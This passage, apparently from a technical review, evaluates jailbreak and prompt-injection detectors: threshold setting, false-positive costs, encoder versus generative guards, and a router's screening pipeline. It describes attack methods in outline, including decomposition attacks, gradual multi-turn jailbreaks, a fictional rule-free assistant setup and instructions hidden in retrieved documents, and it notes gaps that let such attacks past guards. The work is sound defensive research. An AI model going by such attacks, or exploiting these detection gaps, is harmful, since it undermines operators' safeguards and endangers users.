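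All three classifiers failed this test at both thresholds, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several smaller ones around clusters of vectors. A box may have corners that no real text reaches, so a failure could be a false alarm. To check, the researchers looked at the records they had used to build the boxes and found harmful ones with scores between 0.002 and 0.070. These were real misses, below even the threshold of 0.13 that had given BERT perfect recall.

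However, this check also makes the proof look rather unnecessary. The single box surrounds all 10,000 vectors, so one missed record makes the test fail, and running the classifier on those records would have found that record.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version, which fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculates what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. For BERT, the share was 55% at a threshold of 0.48 and 100% at 0.13. These percentages describe the fitted distribution, which may match real text poorly. BERT's recall on the test records was 86% at 0.48, and the paper lists harmful records that score below 0.13.

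A successful proof would still guarantee very little. It would not cover the encoder, so a new harmful prompt could produce a vector outside the box. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the proof wouldn't apply to kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 records. It also wouldn't limit false alarms, since any classifier would pass with a threshold of 0, which flags every prompt.

### Choosing the false-positive rate first

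In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) start from the rate of false alarms that an operator can tolerate. They imagine a model provider checking all of its traffic for prompt injections. Much of that traffic is ordinary chatbot messages, which almost never contain injections because users have no reason to attack themselves. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would deploy a detector that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use.

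The PromptShield paper evaluates detectors by their recall at a very low fixed false positive rate (FPR). It tests five existing detectors and its own, also called PromptShield, which was trained in several sizes.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
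| FMOPS | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTaV3-base | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Prompt Guard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. Two versions of PromptShield differ in the same way. The one based on FLAN-T5-base, a 223-million-parameter Google model, had a slightly lower AUC than the one based on DeBERTaV3 (0.971 against 0.976), but it caught 70.7% of attacks at the same FPR, while the DeBERTaV3 version caught 43.2%.

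Prompt Guard also shows how extreme a useful threshold can be. At the default of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless prompts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to get the FPR down to about 1%, which cut recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at 1% FPR on its own data. However, Jacob and colleagues counted only Prompt Guard's "injection" label, so attacks that it labelled as jailbreaks would have counted as misses.

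No threshold below 1 gave the DeBERTaV3 version an FPR as low as 0.05%, so its zero at that rate doesn't mean that it gave every attack a low score. Several harmless prompts probably had scores so close to 1 that the software rounded them all to the same number. A threshold on the difference between the logits, like the one NeuralTrust publishes, could still separate such prompts.

A similar problem affects *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, a small classifier on Hugging Face. In its developer's evaluations, at most one of 53 scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so changing the threshold has little effect, according to its model card. Any useful adjustment would have to be made very close to 0 or 1.

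The comparison with other detectors somewhat favours PromptShield, because its training and test sets used the same four attack templates, although they came from different datasets and introduced the injected commands with different phrases. Jacob and colleagues also chose every detector's threshold using the test prompts, and say they should have used a separate validation set. The table therefore shows what each detector could achieve if the right threshold were already known. The last column is particularly uncertain because the test had only about 24,000 prompts. If half were harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean six false alarms.

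### When the harmless prompts get harder

A threshold that gives an FPR of 1% does so only on the harmless prompts used to measure it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested three generative guards with two sets of harmless prompts: 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 250 prompts from XSTest that look superficially like harmful requests. The attacks were mostly plain harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Llorente-Saguer chose the threshold separately for each harmless set to give an FPR of 1%.

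| Guard | Recall at 1% FPR, Alpaca | Recall at 1% FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 80.0% to 95.4% | 14.5% to 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 94.4% to 98.5% | 86.9% to 92.5% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 99.7% to 100% | 97.5% to 99.2% |

ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, gave high scores to some XSTest prompts, so its threshold had to rise above the scores of most harmful requests. The other two guards lost much less recall, so a large loss isn't inevitable. But with 250 harmless prompts, an FPR of 1% is only two or three false alarms, so a couple of unusual prompts can move the threshold far.

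An operator who had chosen ShieldGemma's threshold on Alpaca wouldn't see recall fall, because recall depends only on the attacks and the threshold. The false alarms would rise instead. The paper doesn't report by how much, but we can work out a minimum. If a threshold gives recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, recall is at least $R$ at every higher FPR, so the area under the curve is at least $R(1-F)$. With the Alpaca threshold, ShieldGemma caught 95.4% of the AdvBench requests, and its AUC for AdvBench against XSTest was 0.856. Therefore

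$$F\ge 1-\frac{0.856}{0.954}\approx 10\%$$

The threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary instructions must have flagged at least 10% of the harder harmless prompts.

Jacob and colleagues trained one version of PromptShield without chatbot conversations and set its threshold using requests from applications. That version flagged many more harmless conversations than the version trained on both conversations and application requests. But adding conversations to the training data lowered recall on application requests from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold, a drop they describe as modest.

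Text length may also affect the false-positive rate. *PIShield* (2025), which proposes a rival injection detector, reports extremely high false-positive rates for three existing detectors (DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker) on long harmless documents. None of these results comes from a ModernBERT classifier, but any classifier's threshold could be wrong for a kind of harmless text missing from the sample used to set it.

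### Setting the threshold on real traffic

An operator can avoid much of this problem by choosing the threshold on its own harmless prompts. For an FPR of 0.1%, it could score 10,000 of them and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. With only ten false alarms, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, we can be 95% confident that its FPR is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000 prompts with none flagged.

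Unlabelled traffic can also contain attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, and a good classifier will give most of them the highest scores. An operator who assumed the whole sample was harmless would set the threshold too high, among the attacks' scores, and miss many later attacks. The operator can avoid this by reading only the highest-scoring prompts, perhaps a hundred, and removing the attacks before choosing the threshold.

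### Putting a cost on each error

A target such as 0.1% is still arbitrary unless it reflects what errors cost. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing an attack and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per prompt is

$$\pi\,C_m(1-R)+(1-\pi)\,C_f F$$

The operator should choose the threshold that makes this as low as possible.

Suppose two services each receive a million prompts a day, including 1,000 attacks, and both use a detector with the recall that Jacob and colleagues measured for the Llama version of PromptShield. One service is a shop's chatbot, where a missed attack costs $10 on average, mostly in embarrassment, and a false alarm costs $1 in lost business. The other is an agent that can run code on a company's systems, where a missed attack costs $200 and a false alarm also costs $1. The dollar amounts are invented, and recall on jailbreaks might differ.

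| FPR | Attacks missed | False alarms | Daily cost, shop | Daily cost, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.05% | 525 | 500 | $5,700 | $105,400 |
| 0.1% | 347 | 999 | $4,500 | $70,300 |
| 0.5% | 122 | 4,995 | $6,200 | $29,400 |
| 1% | 52 | 9,990 | $10,500 | $20,400 |

The shop should choose an FPR of 0.1%, although the detector would then miss more than a third of the attacks. At 1%, the shop would be slightly better off with no detector. The agent service should choose 1%, and might do better still at a higher rate that isn't in the table.

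Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% catches about 225 more attacks and adds 3,996 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra attack caught. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than about 18 times as harmful as a false alarm. An operator needs to estimate only that ratio, which is easier than estimating each harm separately.

The base rate matters just as much. If attacks rose to 1% of the shop's traffic, its best choice in the table would change from 0.1% to 1%. An operator that suddenly receives many more attacks may therefore have good reason to lower its threshold temporarily.

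If the scores were well calibrated for the service's own traffic, there would be a simpler rule. Flagging a prompt with attack probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

This gives a threshold of 9.1% for the shop and 0.5% for the agent. These thresholds apply to the true probability that a prompt is an attack in traffic where attacks are rare. For a classifier calibrated on data that is half attacks, the equivalent thresholds are 0.990 for the shop and 0.833 for the agent. Since scores are often poorly calibrated, it is safer to measure recall and FPR at several thresholds and compare the costs directly.

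In the BERT example, Kezins and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.48 because it maximised $R-F$, a common criterion known as Youden's J. By the same calculation, this choice minimises the expected cost only if $\pi C_m=(1-\pi)C_f$. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, that condition holds only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What does a missed attack cost?

A missed attack costs nothing if the main model refuses it, so $C_m$ is the chance that the attack works multiplied by the average cost of a successful attack. In Meta's AgentDojo runs, 17.6% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. At that rate, an average cost of $200 per missed attack would mean that each successful attack costs about $1,140 on average.

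The harm is harder to estimate. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak technique four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July.

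| | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

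Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The framework combines all four into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

These scores can't replace $C_m$ in the formula. They are ranks, so a 3 isn't necessarily three times as bad as a 1, and a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. The overall rating would also count likelihood twice, because $\pi$ already includes the frequency of attacks. An operator could instead use the severity scores to sort attacks into groups and estimate a cost for each group.

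Capability gain is probably the most useful of the four scores for setting the threshold, because it depends on the main model as well as the prompt. A jailbreak that gives a user nothing new on a weak model could be serious on a stronger one. Replacing the main model can therefore change the best threshold even if the classifier and traffic stay the same.

The cost of missed attacks also depends on their severity, which a single recall figure doesn't measure. Suppose that 990 of the day's 1,000 attacks are pranks that cost $10 each if missed, and the other ten are serious and cost $20,000 each. A classifier with 95% recall misses 50 attacks, which cost $500 if all of them are pranks but $100,450 if five are serious. The second case is a real possibility because serious attackers are more likely than pranksters to write something new. An operator should therefore measure recall on the most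 harmful attacks separately before setting a threshold.

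## Do larger or differently built detectors do better?

An operator who can't find an acceptable threshold can try a different detector. The main alternative to a small encoder is a generative guard model with billions of parameters. Some write out their reasoning before classifying a prompt, and others accept the operator's own rules as text. They cost more to run, so they are worth using only if they make fewer errors or do something an encoder can't.

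### LeanGuard, a ModernBERT guard that doesn't reason

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) argues that a small encoder is enough. Na fine-tuned ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) on 127,465 examples that another team had prepared for GuardReasoner, a generative guard that writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Each example includes reasoning and the correct labels, but Na's classifier, LeanGuard, learned only from the labels. It has separate outputs for whether a request is harmful, whether the model's answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

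Na averaged the F1 scores for these three tasks. Over three training runs, LeanGuard's average was 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the version of GuardReasoner with about a billion parameters. LeanGuard matched or beat that version on 9 of the 13 test sets.

The tests cover harmful content and refusals, with much less about jailbreak technique than a jailbreak classifier would need. The two models also differ in size, design and pretraining, so we can't tell from the 0.85-point gap which difference matters. Na acknowledges this and claims only that a small encoder is sufficient for these benchmarks.

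### Removing only the reasoning

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained two versions of the same base model with the same data, optimiser and training schedule. One learned to write GuardReasoner's reasoning followed by the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict.

| Base model | F1 with reasoning | F1 with the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (1.24 billion parameters) | 81.35 | 81.42 |
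| T5-base (220 million) | 72.97 | 80.02 |

The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.4, so reasoning made no measurable difference to the Llama model. Reasoning made T5 much worse, probably because small mistakes accumulate as it generates a long text.

This is the best evidence in the dispute because only one thing changes, but it covers a single epoch of training for models with up to 1.24 billion parameters. Na's conclusion extends the result to 3 billion, but the evidence at that size compares two different models, GuardReasoner-3B and LeanGuard.

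Na also tried to find out why the reasoning didn't help. When GuardReasoner wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na takes this to mean that the model decides first and then writes a justification. But consistent verdicts don't show that the reasoning was unnecessary, since a person who works out a sum several times should also get the same answer each time. And changing 5% of the verdicts could easily move F1 by a point or two, which is as large as most of the gaps in this dispute.

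In a second, more convincing test, Na fitted a probe to the model's activations at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to the activations near the start of the reasoning. The probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 at both points. By this measure, the model seems to have reached its verdict early.

### Wrong labels, less data and a strict threshold

Na next changed some of the training labels at random. LeanGuard's F1 fell from 83.04 with the original labels to 80.56 with 30% of them wrong. (These figures come from one run, so 83.04 differs slightly from the average of 82.90.) The F1 of a T5 model trained without reasoning fell from 80.02 to 75.43.

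LeanGuard tolerates random label errors well, but Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so we can't tell which kind of guard tolerates them better. Random errors are also easier for a classifier to ignore than the errors in real datasets. If annotators consistently label harmless role-play as an attack, the classifier will learn to make the same mistake.

Trained on only a quarter of the examples, the encoder reached an F1 of 81.43, 0.6 points below GuardReasoner-1B. An operator that changes its definition of harm could therefore relabel a fairly small set and retrain, without producing new reasoning for each example.

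The two guards differed most at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. GuardReasoner writes an argument for one side before it gives its verdict, so its probability of "harmful" is nearly always close to 0 or 1, which leaves few intermediate scores for ranking inputs. Running GuardReasoner several times on each input and scoring it by the share of "harmful" verdicts might give a better ranking, but would take several times the compute.

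### The case for reasoning without writing it down

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a team unrelated to the one that studied calibration, take the other side of the dispute in *REALGUARD*. They agree that written reasoning is too slow for routine checks but argue that reasoning itself improves accuracy. Their guard reasons by feeding its internal vector back in as the next input, usually a few times at most, instead of generating words. A separate 1-billion-parameter model can write an explanation on request.

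They used nearly the same benchmarks and scoring as Na.

| Guard | Reasoning before the verdict | Average F1 | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-1B | Written | 81.67 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written | 83.95 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD-1B | Internal | 82.88 | 27 ms |
| REALGUARD-8B | Internal | 84.91 | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | None | 84.52 | 54 ms |

GuardReasoner-1B scored 81.67 here and 82.05 in Na's tests, so differences of less than half a point between the two papers mean little. LeanGuard scored 82.90, level with REALGUARD-1B and about two points below REALGUARD-8B. Na didn't test any 8-billion-parameter reasoning guards, so the claim that LeanGuard matches reasoning guards holds only for the smaller ones.

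The table doesn't show that the larger guards do better because of reasoning. REALGUARD started from GuardReasoner's trained parameters, and the extra training alone might have improved it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard gives its verdict without reasoning and scores within 0.4 points of REALGUARD-8B at half the size.

Qwen3Guard's score also depends heavily on how testers treat its middle label, "controversial". The 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 76.46 on harmful requests under the stricter of two label mappings and 83.72 under the looser one. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* sensibly limits comparisons to scores that share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software.

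The timings also help to check Na's estimate that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the compute. Na assumes that each new token requires the model to process the whole input again. Serving software normally stores most of that work. GuardReasoner-1B generates about 279 tokens per input and has about 3.1 times as many parameters as LeanGuard, so for a 300-token input the ratio would be roughly

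$$3.1\times\frac{300+279}{300}\approx 6$$

The encoder therefore saves much less computation than Na suggests. It reduces waiting time more than computation, because GuardReasoner has to generate its tokens one at a time.

Explanations are a separate benefit, because a person reviewing blocked prompts may want to know why the guard flagged them, and an encoder's score gives no reason. A language model judged up to 87.73% of REALGUARD's explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation may not give the real cause of the verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes another design, in which the guard writes its explanation after the decision and the explanation has no effect on the verdict. Na suggests that operators could add explanations to an encoder's verdicts in much the same way.

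### How much does size help by itself?

A larger model has usually learned more during pretraining, so it should be more likely to recognise an obscure drug or an unfamiliar slur. This is difficult to measure by comparing products, because their training data and definitions also differ. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests, for example, Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did far worse than models a third of its size. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall, 83.97%, ahead of models with 12 and 20 billion parameters. These results show that a bigger guard doesn't always catch more, though recall alone isn't enough to determine which guard is best.

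Comparisons within one family are more informative. In the *REALGUARD* tests, GuardReasoner's F1 was 2.3 points higher with 8 billion parameters than with 1 billion. Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 82.98 with 0.6 billion parameters to 84.52 with 4 billion, then stayed at 84.50 with 8 billion. Size seems to help modestly on these benchmarks up to a point, although the benchmarks may contain few inputs that require a larger model's extra knowledge.

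### GLiGuard and the cost of writing an answer

GLiGuard, the 0.3-billion-parameter classifier built on DeBERTaV3, gives similar results against a wider range of guards. In the developers' own tests, its average F1 on harmful prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best of six generative guards. On harmful answers, GLiGuard scored 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the best guard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

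These scores are slightly optimistic because Zaratiana and colleagues chose the flagging rule that did best on the same benchmarks. It flags an input if either the main safety output or one of the harm categories indicates a problem. Without this rule, the prompt score was 87.0. They report only F1, not false-positive rates. On answers to XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that look dangerous, GLiGuard's F1 was 74.3, against 94.7 for WildGuard, which suggests that false alarms are one of GLiGuard's weaknesses.

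GLiGuard is much faster, but its speed advantage depends on the output the other guard has to generate. The developers timed single inputs on an Nvidia A100.

| Guard | 64-token input | 1,024-token input |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion parameters) | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 426 ms | 486 ms |

ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard but runs faster, because it generates only "yes" or "no" while Qwen3Guard generates a structured answer. An operator who needs a faster generative guard should therefore shorten its output before looking for a smaller model.

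### Encoders that judge the answer

For *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon and colleagues trained ModernBERT-family classifiers that take the final question and the main model's answer as input and classify whether the answer is harmful. They need the answer, so they can't replace a check that runs before the main model, but they have an advantage over such a check when a disguised request produces an openly harmful answer.

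The researchers took 1,400 prompts from the public benchmarks JailbreakBench and AILuminate and sent them to four language models using four kinds of attack, which produced 42,899 question-answer pairs. They compared their two Ettin encoders with specialised guards and with general language models instructed to judge safety. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

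| Judge | Recall | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 79.2% | 1% |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 88.8% | 3% |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 57.8% | 2.5% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 85.4% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 34.2% | 2% |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 99.4% | 21% |

The small Ettin model caught far more than Llama Guard 4 at a similar false positive rate. The best general models did better still. The SorryBench judge caught slightly more than the larger Ettin encoder and raised about a third as many false alarms. The instructions given to a judge also matter a great deal, since the judge built on Claude Haiku flagged about a fifth of the harmless pairs.

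Jeon and colleagues suggest that the larger encoder is better at catching harm spread across several messages, but most of the apparent gain could come from a threshold that flags more inputs. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and asks the model to combine the answers. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful results and the larger one missed 11.6%. The larger encoder also flagged about four times as many harmless pairs, and its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.929 against 0.939.

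The labels are also a problem. Jeon and colleagues describe them as labels for the original prompts, copied from the benchmarks. But their figures imply that only about 5% of the pairs counted as harmful, which is far too low for benchmarks made up mostly of harmful prompts. It is unclear what the judges were supposed to detect, so the table is better evidence of how the judges compare than of how accurate any of them is.

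The encoders were much faster. With inputs in batches of eight, the small Ettin model had a median time of 3.6 ms, compared with 718 ms for Llama Guard 4. This ratio of about 200 probably overstates the gap in a well-configured service. Batching raised Llama Guard 4's throughput only from 1.10 to 1.31 inputs per second, but it raised Qwen3Guard's more than fivefold in Zaratiana and colleagues' tests. With one input at a time, the ratio was about 58.

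### Why an average F1 isn't enough

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests guards such as Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, along with several of Nvidia's own, on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, produced it in partnership with Nvidia but says it carried out the analysis independently. The comparison doesn't include a ModernBERT classifier, so it doesn't show whether an encoder would do as well.

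Artificial Analysis's method is still useful because it reports both recall and specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a guard allows. Some guards catch more harmful prompts than others but also block more harmless ones, so Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best for every product.

The main measure, average F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, can obscure that choice. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful prompts and allows 95% of harmless ones on every dataset. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, so the guard's F1 would be about 0.86. In ToxicChat, only about 7% of prompts are toxic, so its F1 would be about 0.65. A lower score on ToxicChat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the guard is worse at real conversations.

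### Rules that the operator writes

The best argument for a generative guard is that it can apply rules written after its training, such as one company's ban on emailing documents outside the firm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when harms change quickly, a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or there are too few examples to train one.

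*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports results on DynaBench, where this ability clearly matters because the benchmark tests whether detectors can tell if conversations break rules supplied with them. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, trained on a fixed list of harms, had a recall of 2.25%, compared with 68.91% for DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to read policies. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of 267 violations and 276 permitted cases, of which Qwen3Guard caught 6 violations with no false alarms and DynaGuard caught 184 with 25 false alarms.

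Both guards have 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. An ordinary ModernBERT classifier would presumably fail for the same reason as Qwen3Guard. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a second guard with the same name, which has 4 billion parameters. Size also made little difference in its developers' test. With policies supplied as text, this guard scored 88.2 and Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 88.8.

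Reasoning may be worth the extra computation here. Na expects it to help when a decision depends on several rules, and *LPG* (2026) provides some evidence. The researchers took cases that broke one rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, gave the new correct verdict 64% of the time without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B did so only 36% of the time, so it often applied its own standard of what is unsafe instead of the policy. This test favors models that call most things safe, but reasoning also raised Qwen3-4B's F1 with the full policy from 26.9% to 55.1%.

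Even so, policy-reading guards are far from reliable. In OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, the larger version had an accuracy of 46.3% on the company's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from.

### Reading the whole conversation

A detector that checks each message separately can miss an attack that develops gradually, and it also has many chances to raise a false alarm.

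*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a detector called JDPI with and without the user's previous messages. It counts a conversation as flagged if any turn in it was flagged.

| Input | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| Current and earlier messages | 4.23% | 21.95% |

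The history reduced both kinds of error, so a different threshold alone can't explain the improvement. The percentages fit a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, in which false alarms fell from 42 to 18 and misses fell from 9 to 6. The small gain in recall could be luck, but the reduction in false alarms is substantial. A false positive rate of 22% is still too high for most services.

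A suitably built encoder can read a long conversation, as a generative guard can. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a two-stage encoder. First, an existing multilingual encoder processes each message separately, up to 256 tokens, and produces a summary vector. A small second network then compares the summaries of up to 24 messages, and can refer back to individual words when the summaries aren't detailed enough. Processing 24 full-length messages separately takes 1/24 as many token comparisons as applying full attention to all 6,144 tokens at once.

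A small model that reads the conversation can compete with a very large one. On 14,038 conversations, Zscaler's detector had a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 92.1%, for an F1 of 0.939. Its F1 was about 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models tested, and its false positive rate was half as high. Zscaler ran the test itself and had trained its detector for this task, while Claude is a general model, so the margin may be smaller on conversations from elsewhere.

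### Which detector for which input?

A small encoder is a reasonable first choice for detecting explicit jailbreak wording, because the evidence is in the prompt itself and recognising an order to ignore earlier instructions requires little knowledge of chemistry or law. A larger model may still do better at a strict threshold. When Jacob and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same prompt injections, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught more than twice as many as DeBERTaV3-base at a false-positive rate of 1%. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms should test both, since the similar F1 scores in LeanGuard's favour don't show which kind does better at such a low rate.

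Disguised harmful requests are harder for an encoder, and GLiGuard misses some that are hidden in elaborate stories. A larger guard's wider knowledge ought to help, but the evidence for this is thin. The *REALGUARD* team tested 3,095 adversarial examples, and its 3-billion-parameter guard scored 94.05 against 93.97 for GuardReasoner-3B, so replacing the written reasoning made almost no difference. On the examples from WildJailbreak, the 3-billion-parameter version even beat the 8-billion one, by 97.46 to 95.65. None of the guards in that comparison was a ModernBERT classifier. Checking the main model's answer is probably a more dependable improvement than using a larger model to check the prompt, because the answer has to contain the harmful material to be useful to the attacker. (A probe on the main model's activations is another option, and one with 12.6 million parameters came within two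 points of WildGuard's F1 on BeaverTails in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).)

In long conversations, a classifier's access to the earlier messages matters more than its number of parameters, and its training data needs to include conversations too. If the verdict also depends on the operator's rules, a guard trained to read policies is the better choice, despite its error rate.

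## How is a classifier fitted into a running service?

A classifier only produces a score. Other software has to send it the right text, compare the score with a threshold and act on the result. Mistakes in that software can matter as much as the classifier's own errors.

The vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that does this job. It sits between an application and several language models, and its main purpose is to choose a suitable model for each request. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, explain how it also screens requests for jailbreaks. (This is a different team from the ones behind the calibration study and REALGUARD.)

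### One prompt through the router

The operator first picks one of four back ends for the jailbreak check: an older BERT model, ModernBERT, mmBERT-32K (a version of mmBERT that accepts 32,768 tokens) or a separate guard model on its own server. The classifier labels text as "benign", "injection" or "jailbreak". A rule fires if the most probable label is "injection" or "jailbreak" and its probability reaches the rule's threshold. An operator can define several rules, and the paper gives two examples.

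| Rule | Text the classifier reads | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, for financial services | The whole conversation | 0.4 |
| Standard | The latest message only | 0.65 |

Suppose a bank customer sends the bank's chatbot two messages that set up a fictional assistant with no rules, then asks a short question about moving money.

1. The router intercepts the request on its way to the model. The application sends it in the usual format and doesn't need to know that the router exists.
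2. The router runs all the checks that the operator's rules need at the same time, including the two jailbreak rules and a classifier that identifies the subject.
3. The subject classifier returns "economics". The strict rule covers all three messages and returns "jailbreak" with a probability of 0.55, so it fires. The standard rule covers only the last message and returns "benign".
4. The operator has told the router to block requests that are about economics and trigger the strict rule. This instruction has the highest priority of those that match, so the router follows it.
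5. The router returns a prepared refusal without contacting any language model.

If the subject classifier had returned "travel", only the standard rule would have applied, and the question would have reached the model. The strict route therefore depends on the subject classifier assigning prompts correctly.

A threshold of 0.4 also excludes very few prompts whose most probable label is an attack, because the most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least 0.33. With only two labels, the minimum is 0.5, so the threshold would exclude none. A prompt with probabilities of 0.45 for "injection", 0.35 for "jailbreak" and 0.20 for "benign" has a combined attack probability of 0.80, yet the standard rule lets it through because 0.45 is below 0.65. An operator who wants finer control should set a threshold on the sum of the two attack probabilities.

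Checking the whole conversation can catch an attack that develops over several messages, but it takes longer. Also, a harmless message that triggers the rule stays in the history, so the router may keep blocking everything the user types afterwards.

The router has a second method for long conversations. It compares each user message with stored examples of attacks and of harmless prompts, and uses the highest score from any message. Liu and colleagues argue that this catches gradual attacks because at least one message has to resemble an attack, but a patient attacker might never send such a message. The paper reports detailed speed measurements for the router but no recall or false-positive rate for its jailbreak detection.

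The router checks the request before adding retrieved documents and stored memories, so the main model can receive text that the classifier never processed. The paper's pipeline filters memories against a list of forbidden patterns but has no similar step for documents. Operators whose applications retrieve files or web pages should scan them separately with a detector trained for that purpose. NeuralTrust, for example, says its classifier is not intended to detect instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs.

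Running the safety checks alongside other checks avoids adding latency only if one of the others takes at least as long. Liu and colleagues say the added latency is "zero" because the checks run in parallel. On an AMD MI300X, a large data-centre chip, three classifiers running in parallel took 19 ms for 512 tokens, 105 ms for 8,192 and 756 ms for 32,768. When 20 of the longest requests arrived together, the median wait was almost ten seconds.

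### What should happen after a flag?

Blocking is the simplest response to a flag, but there are others, and they change what a false alarm costs.

| Response | If the prompt is harmless | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets no answer | The attack stops |
| Ask the user to rephrase | The user loses some time and may trigger another flag | The attack stops, but the attacker is invited to try again |
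| Send to a stronger detector | The user waits slightly longer | The attack stops if the second detector also flags it |
| Log and let through | The user notices nothing | The attack reaches the main model, and the operator can find out later |
| Hold for human review | The user waits for minutes or hours | The attack stops if the reviewer recognises it |

In the earlier example of a service with a million prompts a day, reviewing the 10,940 flagged prompts at 30 seconds each would take about 91 hours a day. Human review is more realistic for a small number of risky actions where a short wait does little harm, such as an agent's request to transfer money.

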